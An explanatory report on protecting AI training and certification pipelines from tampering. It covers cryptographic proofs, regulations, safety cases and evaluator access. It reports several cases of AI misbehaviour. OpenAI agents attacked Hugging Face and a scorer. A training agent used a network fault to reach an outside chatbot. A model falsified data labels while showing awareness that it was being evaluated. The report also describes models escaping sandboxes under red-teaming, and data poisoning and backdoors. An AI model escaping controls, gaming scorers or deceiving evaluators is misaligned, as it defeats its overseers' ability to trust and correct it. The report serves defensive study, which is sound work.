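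Proofs of training still take very long to generate. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported in 2024 that proving one training step on 16 images took about 15 minutes for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Checking the proof took a fraction of a second. At that speed, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove. Even then, the client would have to supply the random numbers, and the proof would not reveal poisoned data.

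Proofs of inference, which cover a finished model's answers, work for far larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider prove that a reply came from a particular set of weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint of the weights. This step takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

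Anthropic and its partners tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. The prover's work grows with the smaller number. One H100 graphics card proved about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checked it in about 17 seconds. Proving a reply took about 72 times as much graphics-card time as producing it, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

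Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, adds that 1,024 tokens is also the maximum for one request, and that a batch of 24 requests took nearly four minutes. That rules out most work by agents. For shorter requests, a regulator could pick 1% of past requests at random and demand proofs for only those, because FlashProve works after the reply. This would add about 72% to the provider's graphics-card time, whereas proving every reply would multiply it by 70. If the provider had used a cheaper model for one reply in twenty, 100 random checks would miss this 0.6% of the time. The provider would have to commit to all its replies before learning which ones the regulator had picked.

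The certifier must also make sure that the committed weights are the tested ones. The published measurements used 4-bit weights, while the ordinary service in the comparison used 8-bit weights. A proof about the 4-bit model gives no assurance about the 8-bit one. Within those limits, FlashProve has an advantage over an enclave because it doesn't need a secret key inside a chip that the provider could open.

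The program that checks the proofs could contain mistakes too. Anthropic's team wrote one checker in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the security theorem. That checker is slow, so users would normally run a faster one in C++, which agreed with it on every test proof. Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

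### Machine-checked proofs of pipeline software

All these methods depend on ordinary software that unpacks files, reads data and calculates hashes. If one of those programs mishandles a malformed file, an attacker may be able to take control of the machine running the check. Testers usually look for such faults by fuzzing: feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs and watching for crashes. Like any finite test, fuzzing can miss a rare failure.

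Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports work with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude turned existing fuzz tests into proofs for 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that no input under 64 megabytes can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check in any of 239 test programs. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), which is too much for a person to read but can be checked by the proof assistant Rocq. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory fault in libexpat, a widely used library for reading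 XML files.

The proofs concern the compiled machine code, so they would catch a fault that the compiler introduced. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives this as a reason for proving properties of finished programs instead of their source code, and presents such a proof for a complete x86 program. x86 is the most common type of processor in servers, but Anthropic's proofs are for a different type, RISC-V. A developer who trains on x86 machines runs different files from the ones the proofs cover, and would need new proofs.

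A program can also run without crashing and still be malicious. The Ultralytics releases that mined cryptocurrency could have been proved not to crash, and so could a compiler that adds a backdoor to every network. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) note more generally that a checked proof shows only that a model of the program meets a particular specification. They argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove.

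Stronger specifications are possible. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows the published standard. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) went further and proved security properties of the software library behind the Signal messaging service, such as the secrecy of the first exchange between two users. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. To know what these lines establish, a reader needs to trust only about 26,000 of them, which contain the specifications and a description of the processor.

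A quantisation tool that rounds to the nearest value would be a good target for similar work, because its correct behaviour is easy to state. A proof that the tool rounds correctly would rule out tampered rounding code, but not a model designed to turn malicious when rounded correctly.

### Which tampering each method detects

| Tampering | Methods that can detect it | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|
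| An intruder replaces the weights after testing | Hash and signature | The deployed system checks the file when it loads it, and the signing key is safe |
| Somebody alters data or code after its creator signed it | Provenance record | The developer checks every hash before training |
| A supplier poisons data before signing it | None of these methods | – |
| The developer departs from the recorded training procedure | Recomputed checkpoints; zero-knowledge proof of training | Exact or nearly exact reproduction; a small model |
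| A tampered tool adds a backdoor during conversion | Reproducible build | The auditor's copy of the tool is honest |
| An honest tool activates a backdoor during conversion | None directly; a test of the converted model may reveal it | The behaviour appears without a rare trigger |
| The developer reports a false test score | Test in protected hardware | Nobody has extracted the attestation key |
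| The provider gives customers a different model | Protected hardware; proof of inference | The committed weights are the tested ones |
| A malformed file takes over pipeline software through a memory error | Machine-checked proof | The proof covers the program that actually runs |

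## What standards, laws and developers require of a secure pipeline

Hashes, attestations and repeatable builds protect a certificate only if developers use them, and few rules require this. Most binding rules set a goal, such as resistance to poisoning, and let the developer choose the methods. Voluntary standards describe the methods in more detail. Aviation has the most thorough certification process, but most of it is meant to catch honest mistakes.

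### European law

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, names several of the attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how the systems behave. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

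An outside intruder is clearly an unauthorised third party, but an employee with legitimate access may not be, and a dishonest developer certainly isn't. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the developer also assesses its own compliance, so the party with the most control over the evidence also judges it.

Under the original timetable, these rules applied from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to AI inside products that other EU laws regulate. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the supporting standards were late. Developers should check the dates against the current text of the Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard, prEN 18282, to support the security requirements. Following such a standard is voluntary, but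 once the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, a developer who follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

Article 15 does not apply directly to the road-sign classifier. The Act leaves cars and aircraft mostly to their own laws, and the Commission only has to take Article 15 into account when it adds AI rules to those laws.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate obligations since August 2025. They must test their models, including with simulated attacks, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the computers they run on. Following a voluntary code of practice is one way to show that they comply. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does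 not specify what this means in practice.

OpenAI keeps its legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to the AI Act, while its *Preparedness Framework* sets out OpenAI's own approach and can go beyond the law. A certifier should check which document contains a given commitment, because OpenAI can presumably drop a voluntary one without breaking the law.

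### Guidance for developers

In the United States, NIST's main guidance on the subject is SP 800-218A, a 2024 supplement to its general practices for secure software development. It recommends that developers check training and test data for signs of poisoning before use, record where the data came from, protect data and weights from unauthorised changes, and verify the origin and integrity of any model they get from someone else. The guidance is voluntary and does not cover how an organisation deploys and runs the finished system. NIST's attack taxonomy helps developers list possible attacks but contains no requirements.

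In May 2025, security agencies from the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance on AI data security. It recommends hashes and signatures for datasets, limits on access, and repeated risk assessments. It says dataset publishers should attach hashes to the raw data and users should check them after downloading, to detect changes made by attackers who take over expired web addresses. It also advises buyers to ask model suppliers to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. A supplier could honestly certify this even if the data contained poisoned examples that nobody had found.

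ETSI, another European standards body, has an AI security standard, EN 304 223, which builds on a specification from 2025. It sets out 13 principles covering a system's life from design to disposal. It requires developers to repeat security testing after a major update and to give users hashes of model components, and it recommends independent testers. The standard uses mandatory wording, but it binds a company only if a law, a contract or the company's own policy adopts it.

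### Tool qualification in aviation

Aviation authorities accept the standard DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C, as a way to show that aircraft software is safe enough. Applicants may propose another way, but most follow DO-178C. The standard grades software by the consequences of failure, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). At level A, 30 of the 71 objectives require somebody other than the author to verify the work.

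Developers must qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a step that the standard requires and nobody checks its output. Qualifying a tool means producing evidence that it works, and a companion standard, DO-330, sets five levels of evidence. For level A software, a tool that could insert an error needs level 1, the most demanding. A tool that could only fail to notice an error needs level 5, the least demanding, or level 4 if its results also justify skipping other checks.

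Suppose a manufacturer wants to certify a runway-detection network at level A. The quantisation tool writes the weights used on the aircraft, so it could insert an error and needs level 1 unless the manufacturer checks its output. A formal verifier needs level 4 if its proofs replace some of the tests. The scorer can only miss an error, so it needs level 5, which requires the manufacturer to test the tool against its stated purpose but not to examine its design.

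This ranking makes sense for accidents. If the network has a 1-in-1,000 chance of having a fault, and the scorer has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of missing it, an undetected fault occurs once in a million times. An attacker can plant the fault and disable the scorer, so the two failures are no longer independent. The agents at OpenAI in July 2026 concentrated on the scorer, the kind of tool that aviation examines least. A certifier who expects attacks should protect the scorer as strictly as the compiler.

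Aviation developers rarely qualify compilers. Instead, they test the compiled program, as far as possible on the aircraft's own type of computer. At level A, they must also account for any compiled code they cannot trace to the source. This tracing could expose a compiler that adds a separate trigger detector to a network. It is much less useful against changes to the weights, because nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement.

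### Safety and security in aviation

Aviation assesses security separately from safety because the two need different arguments. Engineers can estimate how often a part will fail, and a catastrophic failure must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Attacks have no such rate because people choose when to carry them out. Under the standard ED-202A (DO-326A in the US), assessors therefore take the dangerous failures from the safety assessment and check whether somebody could cause them through unauthorised electronic access. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has required security assessments for new large aeroplane designs since 2021.

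Since October 2025, EU rules known as Part-IS have also required companies that design or build aircraft to manage information-security risks that could affect safety. Tampering with training data at such a company would fall under these rules. A firm that only labels photographs normally holds no aviation approval, so the rules apply to it only through its customer's contract.

EASA's guidance on AI is not yet binding, though the agency published a formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning asks applicants to identify the security risks that AI adds to a system and its datasets, document their countermeasures, and verify that these work. It also asks them to keep training and test data separate, trace data to its origin, and show that converting the trained model has not harmed its properties. These requests cover most steps of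 the pipeline, but an applicant can meet them without proving that a dataset contains no poisoned data.

The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International have been writing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for aviation products that contain AI. Members of the drafting committees describe a process for models that developers train and freeze before use. The process controls the quality and traceability of data but mostly leaves attacks to existing security standards. This division could create a gap, because the safety team may assume that the data match their records while the security team concentrates on the aircraft's own connections.

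### Road vehicles

UN Regulation 155, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024, requires carmakers to have a certified system for managing cybersecurity, including risks from suppliers. Regulation 156 requires them to determine whether a software update affects anything covered by the car's approval, but neither regulation explains how to check training data.

ISO 26262, a voluntary safety standard, classifies software tools by whether they could introduce or miss an error and how likely the developer is to notice it. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on the safety of AI in vehicles. In the US, carmakers certify their own vehicles, so no federal authority would examine the road-sign network before sale.

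### A safety case that considers forgery

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) argues that such a case is incomplete unless it also considers attackers. For an AI certificate, this means asking who could have forged each piece of evidence and whether a forgery would look different from genuine evidence.

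Take the claim that the network in the car misreads no more than 3 in 10,000 ordinary stop signs:

| Evidence | Who could have forged it | What would make forgery harder |
|---|---|---|
| A test report with no errors on 10,000 images | Anyone who can alter the scorer | A separate team runs the scorer on its own computer |
| A statement that no test image was in the training data | A supplier that sold both sets | The test team takes its own photographs |
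| A hash showing that the car runs the tested network | Anyone who holds the signing key | Two people must sign each release |

If these protections hold, the claim about ordinary signs is well supported. The carmaker also needs to claim that nobody can make the network misread a stop sign at will. Its evidence for this is a data record that shows no poisoning, but the data supplier could have forged that record by signing poisoned images.

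Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the supplier poisoned the network. A perfect test score leaves the chance at 1%, because a poisoned network would pass too, and testing another 10,000 ordinary images would not change that. The safety case thus shows which claim more tests of this kind cannot support. The carmaker could instead change the car, for example by making it stop wherever a map shows a stop sign, whatever the network reports. An attacker would then have to defeat both the network and the map, so the assessor would also have to ask who could alter the map.

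### OpenAI's measures since the July incident

OpenAI tightened its pipeline after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release to customers. A model has to pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, according to the summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

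During research, OpenAI trains its frontier models without internet access, behind three barriers. A sandbox limits what each model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and network controls cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack these barriers. Its paper *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. These findings are good evidence that OpenAI tests the barriers seriously, and they also show that earlier versions had weaknesses.

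A central system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room itself fails, the output also stops. But the speed of the switch is only part of the problem. 日本時事新聞 reports that in September an agent in training used a fault in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only after two and a half hours. The system now stops a job automatically when it detects a model on the internet, which may be the more important change.

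Other changes protect the evidence more directly. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable, cut back permanent access rights and expanded its security logs. Its new requirements also cover software that a model's output could compromise. A scorer is an example, because it must process whatever the model submits.

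OpenAI stops isolating a model when staff start using it for their work. The model can then reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code, so a faulty or disloyal model could affect the pipeline that produces its successor. At this stage OpenAI relies more on the model's training, on classifiers that block dangerous requests, and on monitoring of everything the model does.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. A certifier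 could use such a document as a list of claims to check, but OpenAI would still write the case and produce most of the evidence.

### Access for outside evaluators

Outsiders can check a developer's evidence only if they can see how it was produced. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the terms. Six METR staff received company hardware, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, so they can observe training and safeguards. Anthropic cannot stop them from publishing. It can require them to remove certain types of information and makes the final decision on what falls into those types, but METR may state publicly how much access it had.

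Customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture are normally off limits. Anthropic says it withholds the architecture because a leak would be damaging and the information is seldom relevant to risk. The claim about relevance is probably true of most risks METR studies, but it is less convincing for tampering, because researchers have hidden backdoors in a network's architecture, and an evaluator who cannot see the architecture cannot look for such backdoors. Anthropic says it can approve exceptions where the architecture is relevant.

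*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's first assessment of this kind, shows how much the right to remove information matters. It discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing, so readers know the evidence exists but have to trust METR's reading of it.

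An evaluator can be critical even when the developer has the power to veto publication. 春夏冬 describes a review that METR published on 20 October under an older agreement, which gave Anthropic that power, though Anthropic removed nothing from the review. METR agreed that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities. It doubted that Anthropic's method would reliably have detected a high risk, and it recommended simulated attacks on the whole monitoring system.

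How evaluators are paid is another weak point. Anthropic wants them to be financially independent of the companies they examine, preferably through a pooled fund or government money. Neither exists yet, so Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work. METR and other nonprofits are discussing arrangements to cover some of the cost themselves.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. Access just before a release can be much shorter. Apollo Research, another evaluator, had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But its output showed awareness of the evaluation in 41% to 51% of samples, so Apollo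 did not treat the low rate as substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

Apollo Research argues that outsiders should also assess the training run, including intermediate versions of the model, the datasets, the reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. This would help detect tampering, because some attacks leave clear traces only at the step where they happen. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, from queries with minimal information to full access to the model's internals with comprehensive information. They would reserve the highest level for cases such as a large jump in ability or a release that depends on the evaluation. A certificate that has to withstand an attack by an insider would need that level even for a model of ordinary ability.

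### Requirements at each stage

Banerjee and Aarne cover protection from insiders in more detail than the official documents do. They recommend that at least two people approve every change to a dataset, a data filter or a deployed model. They also recommend that developers keep data in storage that nobody can overwrite, and log every transformation. They advise having different teams build different filters, so that no single insider knows how to get past all of them, and planting known poisoned data to check that the filters still catch it.

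The table combines these proposals with the other sources. Its middle column includes DO-178C, which is not a law, because certification authorities accept it.

| Requirement | Laws and certification rules | Voluntary standards, company practice and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Record data sources, check hashes and look for poison | AI Act, in general terms, for high-risk systems | SP 800-218A; joint data guidance; ETSI |
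| Restrict and log changes to data, with two approvals | No specific rule | SP 800-218A for restricted access; Banerjee and Aarne for the rest |
| Keep data filters secret and test them with planted poison | No specific rule | Banerjee and Aarne |
| Train without live internet access and with few permanent access rights | AI Act, only as "adequate" cybersecurity for the largest models | OpenAI |
| Separate those who test from those who train | DO-178C for the most critical aircraft software | ETSI recommends independent testers |
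| Keep the scorer secret and out of the model's reach | No specific rule | SP 800-218A for test data; Campus Technology on OpenAI's isolation of exposed software |
| Test the converted model on the hardware that will run it | DO-178C | EASA's concept paper |
| Check the deployed file against the approved one | UN Regulation 156, for vehicle software | ETSI for hashes; Banerjee and Aarne |
| Repeat the affected tests and approvals after a change | AI Act for substantial changes; DO-178C; UN Regulation 156 | ETSI |

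The rules are strongest at the end of the pipeline, where product law already deals with software versions and updates, and weakest on the scorer and the data filters, which conventional software does not have in the same form.

A developer who met every requirement in the table would still miss some attacks, including poison that a supplier signs as genuine and backdoors that need both an honest compiler and a rare trigger. The main defences against the cryptographic backdoors depend on someone other than the trainer choosing the random numbers for training, but the table includes no such requirement.

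A developer could also train many models honestly and keep the most convenient one. Aviation comes closest to preventing this, because applicants normally agree their development plans with the authority in advance. But a developer could still run the search privately before agreeing a plan, as researchers can before pre-registering a study.

Banerjee and Aarne make four proposals to the US government for closing such gaps:

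- Intelligence agencies would test developers' security with simulated attacks, and private firms would try to poison frontier models.
- NIST would write voluntary frameworks with concrete technical guidance for the whole life of an AI system.
- The Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre where developers and security agencies share information about threats.
- Research agencies such as DARPA would hire three programme managers, for detecting subverted models, securing infrastructure and controlling untrusted models.

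Attempts to poison a real frontier model would be the most informative, since the published experiments used much smaller models. A centre for sharing information about threats might have helped OpenAI connect the Hugging Face breach with its own agents sooner. The proposed NIST frameworks would remain voluntary, so they would do little to stop a developer that intends to cheat.

### Cost, secrecy and small developers

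Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of their safeguards would slow developers down, which keeps companies from adopting them. Dividing the work on filters among separate teams may produce worse filters, and it gives more power to the few people who know the whole system. Storage is also a problem if developers save a copy of the model at every training step. A copy of a model with a trillion two-byte weights takes 2 terabytes, so 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes. Saving every thousandth step cuts this to 200 terabytes, but an auditor then has to repeat up to 1,000 steps to check what happened between two copies.

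They call for more research into safeguards that developers can use without much effort. Developers can adopt simpler measures, such as a second approval or a separate machine for the scorer, without waiting for that research. Weak controls can delay work too. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated the agent that had reached the internet.

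The need for secrecy is a more serious objection to outside audits. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators could leak a developer's methods, and that someone who sees the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to work out parts of its design. They suggest giving evaluators temporary accounts on a controlled interface, which would let them analyse a model's internals without releasing the weights and would record everything the evaluators do. Evaluators can also take precautions. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These measures address the risk of leaks, but the public still cannot check conclusions whose evidence stays secret.

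Small developers could not afford the strictest measures. Banerjee and Aarne would apply their requirements only to frontier systems, on the grounds that smaller research projects pose limited risk to the public. That limit is reasonable for national security, their main concern, but it would exempt the road-sign classifier, which could kill people despite being tiny by frontier standards. Aviation's approach suits certification better because its requirements become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, whatever the size of the software or the company. A small supplier of critical components would still face high costs, and might have to rely on its customer to run the independent tests.

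OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. Such a legal duty would stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones. It would also make both the carmaker that installs a network and the small firm that trained it responsible.
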